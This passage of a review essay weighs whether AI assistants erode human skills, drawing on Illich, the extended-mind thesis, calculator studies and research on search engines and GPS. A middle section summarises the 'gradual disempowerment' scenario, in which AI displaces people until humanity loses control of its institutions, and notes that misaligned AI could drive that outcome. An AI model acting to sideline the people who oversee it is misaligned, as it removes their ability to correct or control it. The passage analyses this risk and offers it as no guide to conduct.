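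The pressure to use general assistants would come largely from competition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, suggests that people will have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI acting alone. Such teams could win on speed or cost even if their work reflected human values less well. A freelance illustrator would lose commissions to rivals who use AI, including some whose pictures she and her clients liked less. This part of the critics' argument is plausible wherever buyers care more about price than about how the work was made. It doesn't apply to a person writing for pleasure, or to an employer who pays by the hour and can't tell assisted work from unassisted work.

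People who avoid assistants would also have to live with what other people produce with them. Bilbro thinks generated text will make it harder for everyone to trust what they read, while the profits go to a few. *Remembering the Human Microcosm in the Age of Mechanized Intelligence* compares language models to the enclosures that turned England's common land into private property. It contrasts them with the alphabet and the printing press, two of Illich's favourite tools, which opened an intellectual commons to anyone who learned to read. The comparison with enclosure is imperfect, because enclosure shut villagers out of their pasture, whereas training a model on a book doesn't stop anyone from reading it. The damage would have to come from the volume of new text, which is a negative externality, like pollution, unless it also defeats the purpose for which people write.

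### Tool, agent or environment

Critics disagree about whether a better kind of AI could fix the problems they see. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* accepts AI as convivial when it works as a tool, meaning a specialised system that people use on a specific problem, and not as an agent. Its example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and leaves scientists to decide what to do with the predictions.

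Their distinction concerns who is in control, which is a poor guide to who gets the practice. A chatbot that never acts on its own can still write every essay a student hands in, while an agent that rebooks cancelled flights may not weaken any skill worth keeping. The distinction also fits general assistants poorly. Even an assistant that only answers questions is not specialised, so it falls outside their definition of a tool although it isn't acting as an agent.

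Brake's remedy has a similar gap. He likes software that people can run on their own machines, and he thinks generative AI would have to become easier to understand, easier to modify and narrower in scope. Running a model at home would protect people from price rises and forced upgrades, but if it wrote their essays, they would get no more practice than they would with a rented one. Narrowing what the model does seems more likely to help.

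In *Your AI Is Not a Tool* (2026), Sacasas argues that "tool" is the wrong word for AI, because people can pick up a tool and put it down, whereas AI is an environment that changes them however carefully they use it. He has some support from Illich, who later decided that his early work was inadequate because society had passed from an age of tools to an age of systems, and nobody can stand outside a system. Sacasas's evidence is weaker, and he admits that it is anecdotal. He quotes a reader at a company of 600,000 people who believes that the teams using AI most carefully are losing the ability to tell a good option from a safe one. Researchers could test the reader's claim by comparing careful users with careless ones. Calling AI an environment also assumes that people can't leave it, which a claim of radical monopoly has to prove.

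### Why generality could make AI different from the car

Sacasas quotes the writer Antón Barba-Kay, who objects that "tool" suggests a limited set of uses, whereas AI is "as multifarious as language". This breadth may be the critics' best reason for expecting AI to do more damage than cars.

A motorist who has become unfit can still read about exercise, plan a training programme or campaign for better pavements, because driving has not weakened those abilities. But to relearn a lost mental skill, or learn another in its place, people need to read closely, keep at a problem when they are stuck and notice their own mistakes. They practise these abilities on the same kinds of task that they can now give to an assistant. Someone who hands over enough of these tasks might lose both a skill and part of the ability to learn a replacement.

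The argument depends on how general those abilities are. Psychologists have mostly found that practice at one task does little for performance at very different ones. If that holds here, people who gave up writing essays would mainly get worse at writing essays, and could still learn unrelated skills. A general assistant might take over many narrow skills at once, but the losses would be separate, and people could in principle reverse each one. Because the assistant is general, it could also teach its users whatever skills they had lost. So the argument is a stronger reason to worry about children, who are still learning how to learn, than to expect a general collapse among adults.

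Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a different argument based on AI's generality. When calculators took over arithmetic, people moved on to harder mental work. If AI can do nearly all mental work, there may be nothing harder left to move to. This could happen even if people remained just as able to learn, since an accountant replaced by AI could retrain successfully and find that AI had already taken the new job too.

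### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit and colleagues extend this into a long-run account of how humanity could lose control of its institutions. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they depend on human participation. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers, which gives ordinary people some influence even when they have no vote. As AI takes over the work, that influence shrinks. Losing influence in one area then weakens it in others, since people with less economic power have less say in politics and culture. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss could be permanent, and they count it as an existential catastrophe.

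Nobody has to intend this. A company gives work to AI because its competitors do, and refusing becomes harder as more people accept, much like the network effect Gabriel Dupuy described for cars. The paper also describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and institutions stop investing in human skills that they expect AI to replace. This adds to the Illichian argument, because a skill can decline before AI is any good at it. A student who gives up studying translation because she expects no jobs in it won't become a translator, even if the software turns out worse than expected.

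Illich feared that people would be unable to do without their institutions, whereas *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a risk closer to the reverse, that institutions could do without people. A population could keep all its skills and still lose its influence because nobody needed to employ it. The paper therefore supports the claim that refusing AI will become a disadvantage, but it describes counterproductivity only if the institutions also stop doing what people built them to do.

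Tom Davidson, who writes on the risks of advanced AI, gives the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. He argues that the convincing versions of the scenario either need misaligned AI (systems that don't pursue what people want) or end with a few humans holding power. Even if wages vanished, people would still own capital, and governments could tax AI systems' earnings. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them. He guesses that everyone losing power despite solved alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

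Defenders of the scenario answer that people can keep formal power while losing actual control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends it. However, English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor model for a change that nobody notices. Davidson seems right that the scenario has trouble explaining how the people at the top would lose control. His objection is less comforting for everyone else, since he expects only a small fraction of people to own the capital that matters.

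Davidson also thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to well-aligned AI, because it could be wiser and less selfish than people. If he is right, such an AI would be like piped water in a large city, which people can't do without but which does its job. Illich would still have objected, because he valued people's freedom to act for themselves as well as the results, so evidence about results can't settle the disagreement.

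Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a sociologist's objection to the same scenario. He complains that its feedback loops all make matters worse, as if people would not resist being displaced. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. He adds that the professionals AI now threatens may be better at organising than earlier workers, and that Europe, China and the United States are likely to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules.

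Not all of his examples support his argument. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and he expects that people whose jobs depend on AI companies could form a bloc that defends further dependence, much as licence holders came to influence the rules of the road. A strike also works only while the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that need to disappear. People who want to resist would therefore do better to start while their employers still depend on them.

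## The case that handing work to tools extends people

Critics of AI assistants tend to judge people by what they can do alone. Some philosophers think this is the wrong test, because people have always done part of their thinking with things outside their heads. Other defenders of assistants point to the history of earlier tools, the economics of specialisation, or the needs of people with nobody to ask for help.

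### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape by 90 degrees takes about a second in the head but only about 0.3 seconds on the screen with a button, and players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that turning the shape with the button should count as thinking too, because the only difference is that it happens outside the skull.

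They then apply the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because he uses the notebook just as she uses her memory.

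Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything a person can look up counts as a belief. Otto rarely acts without checking the notebook when it might be relevant, he can find things in it easily, and he automatically trusts what he finds. He also wrote each entry because he had accepted it as true, though they are unsure whether this last condition is necessary. They thought the internet would probably fail several of these conditions for most people.

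If Clark and Chalmers are right, testing people without their assistants may be a mistake, just as it would be unfair to judge Otto without his notebook. The whole system performs worse without its external part, they write, "just as it would if we removed part of its brain". They also suggest that children's brains develop to work with the language and tools around them, so some of what critics call never-skilling could be normal development.

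They accept that the brain has one advantage because people take it everywhere, but they answer that a calculator can be just as dependable if it is always there when people need it. So their argument makes unaided ability matter less only while the tool stays available.

The extended mind thesis also gives people no reason to let their unaided abilities lapse. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) imagine that Inga looks up an address in a notebook although she could have remembered it. They conclude that the notebook can still be an extension of her mind, just as pen and paper can be for someone who can multiply 777 by 999 in his head. Someone can therefore believe in the extended mind and still want assistants that leave people able to work alone.

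### Whether a rented assistant can qualify

Assistants do well on availability. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, an online tracker that draws on users' reports, counted 22 ChatGPT incidents totalling about 22.5 hours in the year to 3 September 2026. That is roughly 0.26 per cent of the year, while Inga cannot consult her memory when she is asleep, which is about a third of the year. But an outage affects many people at once, and Miller (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok Are Down for Thousands of Users*, reported that three rival assistants had failed on the same day. Someone who forgets an address can usually ask a friend, but not if the friend relies on the same service. According to Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Clark also worries that power cuts or cyberattacks could leave people without the services they think with.

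Trust is a bigger problem. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that Otto doesn't fact-check his notebook, but people shouldn't automatically accept what an assistant tells them. They conclude that people who use an assistant well are consulting it, not extending their minds into it. Frankel reports that Clark himself advises thinking about a subject before turning to AI, and treating the AI "like a colleague that sometimes has great ideas" and is sometimes badly wrong. People who follow this sensible advice don't trust an assistant the way Otto trusts his notebook. Anyone who does trust it that way meets the condition but also accepts its mistakes.

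An assistant's answer also often contains information that is new to the user, so it can hardly count as something she already believed. The Tetris button is a better comparison, because it only has to do part of the thinking. *AI Extenders*, by Hernández-Orallo and Vold, offers a version of the theory that suits assistants better. As Margondai and colleagues describe it, this version doesn't require automatic trust, and it accounts for how AI adapts to its users and can do far more than a notebook, which brings risks of lost ability, dependence and manipulation. This is probably the most defensible form of the extended-mind view, but holding it means accepting much of what the critics say.

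Otto writes his own notebook, but a company controls what most assistants produce. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. A 2019 experiment that Frankel describes suggests he might not notice. Researchers at the University of Waterloo asked volunteers to memorise a list of words and let them type it out as an aid. The researchers then secretly added a word to the typed list, and the volunteers were highly confident that it had been there all along.

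Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, objects to paying monthly rent for part of one's own mind and finding adverts in it. He quotes Chalmers's defence that such tools, including books, computers, cars and furnaces, have mostly "made us better off, not worse". Stronge replies that Google is a private company that keeps profiting from its users, which isn't true of books or heating in general. Cars are also an odd example for Chalmers to choose, since they were Illich's main example of a radical monopoly. Chalmers admits that people who rely on cars become less able to walk or run. He may be right that cars were worth that loss, but this doesn't help commuters who don't have one.

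Stronge wants public or cooperative ownership, and assistants that people can run on their own machines. A locally run assistant would at least stay the same until its owner changed it, like a notebook. But public ownership alone would not prevent a radical monopoly.

The more closely an assistant resembles part of someone's mind, the more serious it is that a company controls it. Tech Policy Press' *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI* quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on a personal assistant that would record "every conversation you've ever had in your life". Such an assistant would be much more like Otto's notebook than today's assistants are, because it would hold the user's own past, but a company would keep it. Chalmers thinks that stealing someone's smartphone may be closer to assault than to theft. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026)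 makes the more modest claim that even if a system only supports a person's reasoning, anyone who disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what they cut off. These are good reasons for companies not to withdraw or alter assistants carelessly, but not for people to become dependent on them.

Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, adds the condition that people must keep checking that the tool deserves their trust and be able to disconnect it if it doesn't. This is close to Illich's requirement that people can leave a convivial tool alone. But checking takes knowledge, and someone who can't read French can't easily tell whether an assistant's translations from French have got worse. If Oliveira is right, people need some unaided ability to extend their minds safely, so the extended-mind argument cannot show that losing that ability is harmless.

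### Writing and calculators

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BCE, Socrates tells of an Egyptian god who invents writing and offers it to humanity. The Baffler's *Think Nothing of It* quotes King Thamus's complaint that learners will stop using their memories and will have "the show of wisdom without the reality". Defenders of new technology can point out that his complaint survives because Plato wrote it down. Few people now think literacy made humanity less intelligent.

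Thamus may still have been right about memory, since few people who can look up a long poem learn to recite it. Most of us think the exchange was worth it, even if something was lost. His complaint about false wisdom also fits assistants better than books. A reader still has to follow the argument, and a writer has to compose it, whereas someone can hand in an assistant's essay without doing either. The lesson of history also depends on which tools one picks, and cars are a less comforting example than writing.

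Calculators provide better evidence, because researchers compared students who used them with students who didn't. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, and report that calculators improved students' ability both to calculate and to solve problems. Hembree and Dessart (1986) pooled 79 studies and found that average students who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally got better at pencil-and-paper work too, except in fourth grade, when American children are nine or ten. Sustained use seemed to hold those children back. Ellington (2003) pooled 54 studies and found clear gains when students could also use calculators in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, but calculator use did not hinder students' skills.

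This is strong evidence against the idea that a tool always weakens the ability it replaces, but weaker evidence about assistants. The students were still having ordinary mathematics lessons, and they had to decide what to calculate before a calculator could help. An assistant can solve the whole problem and show the working. Margondai and colleagues similarly distinguish earlier tools, which stored information and did sums but left people to compose their own thoughts, from generative AI, which also does the composing. They regard the claim that this makes AI more harmful as a hypothesis with only early, limited support.

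They also cite an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. People whose memory is failing may well give up on computers, so this association doesn't show that technology protects the mind.

### Specialisation

Losing an ability can also be worthwhile if it frees time to learn another. A surgeon may not be able to bake bread, but she used the time to learn surgery. *Notes on a World with Generative AI* (Askitas, 2025) places AI in a long history in which people have handed over part of the work of digestion, then of muscles, and now of thinking.

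Fan's notation can express the economic argument. If ΔKᵢ is the change in one of a person's unaided skills and vᵢ is how much that skill is worth, the person is better off in skills overall when

Σ vᵢ ΔKᵢ > 0

A decline in one skill doesn't refute the claim that handing work to tools extends people, because they may have gained more in another. But defenders of AI who argue this need to show which skill has improved.

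Economists also argue that specialisation increases output even when one side is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 letters or check 50 contracts, while a clerk can draft one letter or check one contract. Checking a contract takes the AI as long as drafting two letters, but takes the clerk only as long as drafting one. The office therefore gets more done if the clerk checks contracts and leaves the letters to the AI. Askitas reports that some economists rely on this principle, called comparative advantage, to predict new roles for people, while Daron Acemoglu warns of mass unemployment.

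The example assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If the office can cheaply run another copy, it has no reason to pay the clerk more to check a contract than the AI would cost, which might be very little. Comparative advantage could therefore leave the clerk with useful work that pays too little to live on.

People may also have no chance to use the time they save to learn, as with the translator whose agency sends her more contracts. Some skills are also steps towards others, and Askitas warns that AI might break the ladders by which people become experts. A junior analyst may learn to judge forecasts by making bad ones, so she can't gain that judgement by handing the forecasting to a tool.

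Illich would have objected to the comparison with the surgeon, because he thought people already depended too much on professionals. But this is a problem for his followers, since an assistant might make people less dependent on lawyers, doctors and teachers.

### People with nobody to ask

A tenant who receives an eviction notice may not understand it and may be unable to afford a solicitor. An assistant can explain the notice in her own language and help her write a reply. She loses no skill, because she couldn't do this before, and she can now deal with her landlord herself. Disability provides similar cases, including Otto's. *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health*, by Vold and Hernández-Orallo, considers AI extenders for people with cognitive and mental-health conditions.

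In *Convivial Conversational Agents*, Calvo and Peters (2025) use Illich's own ideas to argue that chatbots could widen access to care. Nearly a million people in Britain have dementia, and most would rather live at home for as long as possible. One model of home support requires a case officer for every 40 patients, or 25,000 officers for the whole country. Calvo and Peters think the health service could not afford that many and might not be able to recruit them. Their team is experimenting with chatbots that could do routine check-ups, be the first to respond to urgent needs and help families with home-care equipment.

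Calvo and Peters also warn that, because health services often count contacts between carers and patients, a chatbot could increase the count while relatives and nurses talked to the patient less. The service would then record more contacts but have lonelier patients, which would be counterproductivity. Calvo and Peters accept that it will sometimes be best to leave AI out. They prefer designs that support existing relationships, such as voice-assistant mindfulness exercises that people with early dementia do with their carers. They know of no way to measure conviviality in Illich's sense. They suggest using questionnaires instead, but these measure how individuals feel and could miss what happens to a family.

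The argument from access is strongest where people have no human help to lose. It is weaker where a hospital or council can use an assistant as an excuse to withdraw help it already provides. People with little schooling may also be the least able to spot an assistant's mistakes. And the tenant may be no better able to deal with the next notice by herself, which is the kind of outcome researchers try to measure in trials of AI tutors. Even so, depending on a cheap assistant seems better than having no help.

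### Illich's learning webs

Illich saw a use for computers in learning. In *Deschooling Society* (1971), he proposed replacing schools with "learning webs" made up of four services: a directory of learning materials, a list of people willing to teach their skills, a system for finding fellow learners, and a directory of professional educators. To find a partner, someone would describe an activity, and a computer would send back the names and addresses of everyone who had entered the same description.

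He wanted these services to give people access to resources at any time in their lives. Assistants do this better than anything he described.

But Illich also wanted people with knowledge to share to be able to find those who wanted to learn it. An assistant could introduce a learner to a retired welder who lives nearby, but if it explains welding itself, the learner may never contact the welder. Illich warned that more "educational hardware or software" would not deliver universal education. An assistant that replaces the other people in the web is closer to what he warned against than to what he proposed.

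Assistants also give their users less control than the telephone does, because the company that runs an assistant can decide what it will discuss. Steve Jobs called the personal computer a "bicycle of the mind". Imagining the Digital Future's *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind* argues that the comparison fails for AI assistants because a cyclist stays completely in control. An assistant that ran on the learner's own machine and put her in touch with other people would come much closer to Illich's proposal.

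### Where the two sides part

Both sides can accept that people often do more with an assistant than without one. They disagree about six further questions:

1. Does unaided ability fall when people use assistants? The calculator studies suggest that it need not, but an assistant can take over much more of a task.
2. Does a loss of ability matter if the tool is always there? The answer depends on how reliable and affordable assistants remain, and on how much people need to know in order to check them.
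3. Is use still optional? A specialist who chose to give up a skill is in a different position from someone whose employer or customers left her no choice.
4. Do individual gains survive when everyone has an assistant? A better job application may be worth little if all the other applications improve as well.
5. Is there a threshold? Assistants could do harm that grows steadily from the start, in which case the critics would be right about the harm but Illich would be wrong about the second watershed.
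6. Can design prevent the harm? If it can, people may be able to keep most of the benefits without losing the ability to work alone.

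## What search engines and satellite navigation did to memory and wayfinding

Search engines and satellite navigation took over mental work long before AI assistants did, so they are an early test of whether unaided ability falls when people use such tools. There is fairly good evidence that people remember less when they expect a tool to store the information. The evidence that they lose the ability to remember, or to find their way, is much weaker.

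### Remembering less of what a computer has saved

In 2011 the psychologists Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner published four experiments on memory in *Science*. In the second, about 60 people read 40 pieces of trivia, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Afterwards they wrote down as many statements as they could remember. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled about 12 of the 40, while those who expected it to save them recalled about 8. If the groups were of equal size, the published test result implies a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for psychology.

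This is a shift in what people remember rather than a loss of ability, since similar people remembered more when they thought they would have nothing to fall back on. The experiment compared only two conditions, so it can't reveal a threshold. The Psychologist, published by the British Psychological Society, pointed out that the study didn't involve the internet and that notebooks or friends might have had the same effect.

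Sparrow and her colleagues also suggested that people remember where to find information better than the information itself. In their fourth experiment, 32 people who expected the computer to save each statement in a named folder recalled 49 per cent of the folders but only 23 per cent of the statements. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was unfair, because they gave people a hint for each folder, such as asking where the statement about the ostrich was, but no hints for the statements.

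Nagam (2023), in *Internet use, users, and cognition*, gave 22 Californian school pupils hints for both the folders and the statements. They recalled 35 per cent of the folders and 31 per cent of the statements, a gap small enough to be chance. The order of the questions mattered much more, as pupils recalled about 45 per cent of the statements when asked about the statement first, but only 16 per cent when asked about the folder first. Nagam also repeated the comparison between saved and erased statements with 20 of the pupils, who recalled about 14 per cent of the saved statements and 25 per cent of the erased ones. This agrees with the 2011 result, but the sample is tiny.

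Later work suggests that the effect depends on whether people trust the storage. Schooler and Storm found that people remember saved information less well than deleted information if they think the saving is reliable. But *Responsible remembering and forgetting as contributors to memory for important information* cites several studies, including one by Storm and Stone, in which people who could store some material reliably were better at remembering other material. Defenders of specialisation describe the same exchange on a larger scale.

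Studies in which people choose what to save are harder to interpret. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, participants could save pairs of words and get hints about them later. Without the hints, they remembered the unsaved pairs better. They may have put less effort into the pairs they saved, or they may have saved the difficult ones. *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading* supports the first explanation. In its experiments, each with 40 students, people who could keep word lists in a text file did less mental work on the individual words and the connections between them.

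### The experiment that others could not repeat

Sparrow's first experiment tested whether hard questions make people think of the internet. Participants answered easy or hard trivia questions, then saw words in red or blue and pressed a key to identify each word's colour. People usually respond more slowly when the word is already on their mind. After hard questions, participants took 712 milliseconds on average to respond to computer words such as "Google", compared with 591 for other words.

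*Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports attempts to repeat 21 experiments from the two journals. The researchers usually chose the first experiment in each paper with a significant treatment effect, so they tested this experiment rather than the one with the erased statements. They tested 234 people and found no significant slowing.

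The original researchers had not answered requests for their materials, and Sparrow objected to the design afterwards. The replication showed each word more than once and asked people to hold one six-digit number in mind through a whole block of words, whereas the original used a new number for every word. In *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, Hesselmann (2020) changed both features and replaced dated terms such as "Netscape" with newer ones. He tested 117 people and analysed the 89 aged 44 or under, an age limit he had not planned in advance. After hard questions, they took 821 milliseconds to respond to internet words and 825 to respond to the others. The results were about five times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

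So people who don't know an answer may not automatically think of Google. But this has little bearing on whether search engines weaken memory, because someone can think of Google often and still have a good memory. The experiment with saved and erased statements is more relevant to that question, and neither team tried to repeat it.

### How searching affects people's view of their own knowledge

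Fisher, Goddu and Keil reported in 2015 that people who had looked up explanations online then rated their own ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who hadn't searched rated theirs. This is a mistake about how much one knows, rather than a shift in memory or a loss of ability. It could still lead to a loss of ability, because people who think they already understand a subject have less reason to study it.

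*Google effects on memory* (Gong and Yang, 2024) pooled 35 comparisons from 22 articles, with 30,889 participants. Average effects ranged from 0.39 standard deviations for studies of behaviour to 1.01 for studies that used physiological measurements such as brain scans, although the second figure is so uncertain that it could be due to chance. The articles cover very different kinds of research, including work on reading from screens instead of paper and on whether having a smartphone available interferes with memory. Individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38.

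Gong and Yang also write that the effect is stronger on phones than on computers and weaker among people who know more, but neither factor is among those they report testing. They also do not compare different amounts of searching in a way that could show whether harm begins at some level of use. Their average is therefore a poor guide to whether search engines have damaged anyone's memory. The experiments on saved statements are smaller but easier to interpret.

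### Following directions

Satellite navigation, commonly called GPS, takes over more of the task than a search engine does. A driver who follows spoken directions doesn't have to choose a route, watch for landmarks or keep track of where she is.

People who navigate by GPS tend to learn less about the route. *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes a study by Ishikawa and colleagues in which people walked six routes. One group used GPS, another used maps, and a third had already walked each route once with a guide. At the end of each walk, the GPS users were worse than the guided group at pointing back to the start and at drawing the route. They had put less effort into learning the way, much like the people who expected a computer to save their trivia.

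Brain scans fit this explanation. Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017), in *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, scanned people as they navigated through filmed streets. The hippocampus, which is essential for remembering places, was less active when people followed instructions than when they chose the turns themselves. Its activity rose with the demands of the route only when they were choosing. Because the scans recorded activity during a journey, they don't show how years of using GPS affect the brain.

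### Whether people who use GPS more get worse without it

Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, note that there is little research on whether using GPS affects people's ability to navigate without it. In one of the few studies, Dahmani and Bohbot asked 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, how many hours they had used GPS in their lives. The drivers then had to learn where objects were in two computer mazes, one with twelve paths and one with eight, surrounded by landmarks such as mountains and trees.

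Drivers with more GPS experience noticed fewer landmarks and drew poorer maps of the eight-path maze, but the correlations were weak. The significant ones for lifetime GPS use were between −0.20 and −0.26, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no relationship, so GPS use accounted for roughly 4 to 7 per cent of the differences between drivers on those measures. Lifetime GPS use had no significant relationship with six of the eleven measures, including how quickly drivers learned either maze.

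About three years later, only 13 of the 50 came back for another test. The researchers had not planned a follow-up, and many of the others had moved away or could not be reached. Those who had used GPS for more hours since the first test tended to decline more in map drawing, with a correlation of −0.52. In the twelve-path maze, the correlation was 0.05 for the first test trial and −0.68 for the second. Correlations can easily vary this much in a sample of 13.

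Dahmani and Bohbot think GPS probably caused the decline, although they warn against drawing strong conclusions. They argue that if poor navigators had turned to GPS to compensate, heavy users should have rated their own sense of direction lower, and they didn't. But this assumes that people know how good they are at navigating. In the same study, self-rated sense of direction was unrelated to performance in the eight-path maze. In the twelve-path maze, people who rated themselves highly learned faster but then made more mistakes on the second test trial. The study shows little more than a correlation that is consistent with a loss of ability.

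They also describe the decline as dose-dependent, because it was greater among people who used GPS more. Their correlations measure how closely the results follow a straight line, so they can't show whether, for example, an hour a week does no harm and ten hours do a lot.

A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found that people who relied more on GPS navigated about as well as people who relied on it less. In the study, 817 American adults played a phone game in which they studied a map, then steered a boat to a series of checkpoints from memory. Earlier research had found that performance in the game predicts how well people find their way in real streets. The study measured reliance on GPS with six of the seven questions that Dahmani and Bohbot had used, and its sample was large enough to detect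 even a fairly small difference.

The two studies may both be right. The Montreal mazes tested how well people learned places from landmarks, while the boat game had few landmarks and tested how well people remembered a map. GPS might make people notice less of what they pass without making them worse at following a map. But the larger study measured a correlation at one point in time, so other differences between people could mask some harm.

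Yavuz and colleagues looked for something like a threshold in video gaming, but reported no similar comparison for GPS. People who played for at least ten hours a week navigated better than both those who played for five to ten hours and those who played for less than five.

Miola, Muffato and colleagues, in *GPS use and navigation ability*, reviewed 23 studies in 2024 and pooled the results of 18. They separated three outcomes:

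| Outcome | Usual measure | Correlation with GPS use | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of surroundings | Pointing to places, drawing maps | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Sense of direction | People's ratings of themselves | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
| Wayfinding | Errors, time or distance on a journey | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

Eight of the nine experiments on wayfinding tested people while they used GPS, so the last row mostly measures assisted performance and is less reassuring than it looks. The first row is also less clear than it seems, because GPS users did worse in two of the six experiments on knowledge of surroundings, better on at least one measure in two, and no differently in two. All five studies that compared heavier and lighter users found that heavier users knew less. That would happen if poor navigators use GPS more, although GPS could also do harm that a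 short experiment misses. Miola and colleagues judged only seven of the 23 studies to have a low risk of bias.

The remaining wayfinding experiment, by Fajnerová and colleagues, comes closest to testing for lost ability. It is the only experiment in the review by Miola and colleagues that followed GPS users for months. It tested people before and after a period of using GPS and compared them with people who used no aid. After three months, the two groups were about equally good at finding efficient routes and judging directions. However, Miola and colleagues rated the experiment's risk of bias as high, and three months may be too short for a skill to fade.

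A 2024 study in the *BMJ* used American death certificates to compare deaths from Alzheimer's disease across more than 400 occupations. Taxi and ambulance drivers, who navigate for a living, had the lowest share of deaths from the disease, at about 1 per cent after adjustment for age and other factors, compared with about 1.7 per cent for everyone. Constant practice at finding routes might protect the brain, but the pattern could also arise because people whose spatial memory is already weakening may avoid such jobs or leave them early. The study shows only a correlation between occupation and disease, and because the certificates don't record whether the drivers used GPS, it provides very little evidence about satellite navigation.

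### Paper maps, road signs and the library

Whether either tool became a radical monopoly is a separate question that depends on how people fare without it. Satellite navigation does not seem to have become one, at least for ordinary drivers. Paper maps have lost most of their everyday use, but shops still sell road atlases, and road signs still point to the next town. GPS left roads and destinations where they were, unlike faster cars, which pushed shops and workplaces apart. A driver who prefers a map can still make the same journey, though planning it may take longer.

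Elsewhere, people have less choice about navigating without electronic tools. The American government finished withdrawing its traditional paper nautical charts around the start of 2025, although sailors can print charts from its electronic data. In 2017 Britain changed its driving test so that most candidates have to follow directions from a satnav, which the examiner supplies. Couriers and ride-hailing drivers often have to work through an app that gives them the route and shows the customer when to expect them. Institutions can make a product compulsory even if nobody has lost the ability to manage without it, as with the shoes in Illich's example.

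Dahmani and Bohbot give the example of the Inuit, who traditionally find their way by cues such as wind, snowdrifts and the stars. GPS shows the most direct route, which in parts of northern Canada is rarely the best one because it may not be safe. Someone who relies on it too heavily can die if the device breaks down. A traveller who knows how to read the wind and stars can still navigate by them, but if younger people never learn, they will depend on GPS even if no rule requires it.

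Search engines have probably come closer to a radical monopoly. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stopped printing its volumes in 2012, and a lot of information that people once found in directories and leaflets is now only online. Libraries are still open, but a librarian asked about train times will probably look them up on the web. Like the baker who moved out to the ring road, the information has moved somewhere that is hard to reach without a particular product. More competition wouldn't change that. In 2024 an American judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but people who switched to a rival would still be using a search engine.

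Neither tool clearly meets the definition of counterproductivity. People can find far more information than they could before search engines. In six of the eight experiments that tested people while they used GPS, they found their way better than people without it. These tools would fit Illich's description if they made a society know less or get lost more often, but none of these studies measures a whole society.

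### What carries over to AI assistants

People remember less of what they expect to be able to find again, and this is the finding most likely to carry over to AI assistants. Users have little reason to remember an answer if they can ask the assistant again. If the effect depends on people trusting that the information has been saved, more reliable assistants could lead them to remember even less.

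Search engines are a fairly weak guide to the effects of assistants, because the person searching still has to choose between sources, read them and put an answer together. Someone who remembers fewer facts because of Google may still argue from facts as well as ever, and experiments with trivia can't show what would happen if she had an assistant do the arguing too.

Satellite navigation is a better comparison for AI assistants than search engines are, because it also makes decisions for the user. A student who follows an assistant's instructions through a mathematical proof might finish it without learning how to do it, like the walkers who couldn't draw their route.

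Assistants differ from satellite navigation in two ways that make them more worrying. A driver usually finds out when GPS has gone wrong because she ends up in the wrong place, but a reader who doesn't know enough to check an assistant's summary may never discover that it left out the most important objection. Wayfinding is also a narrow skill, so even proof that GPS does no lasting harm would not show what happens when people hand over many kinds of thinking at once.

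None of these studies took GPS away from heavy users for several months to see whether their navigation improved. If it did improve, dependence on GPS would be a fairly mild problem, since anyone who wanted the skill back could practise. The question is more serious for children who have used GPS on every journey, because they may have no earlier skill to recover.

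## What learners can do once the AI assistant is taken away

Trials of AI assistants often let people use the tool, then take it away and test them, which most studies of satellite navigation didn't do. Some learners who had used an assistant did worse on these tests than people who had worked without one, and others did better.

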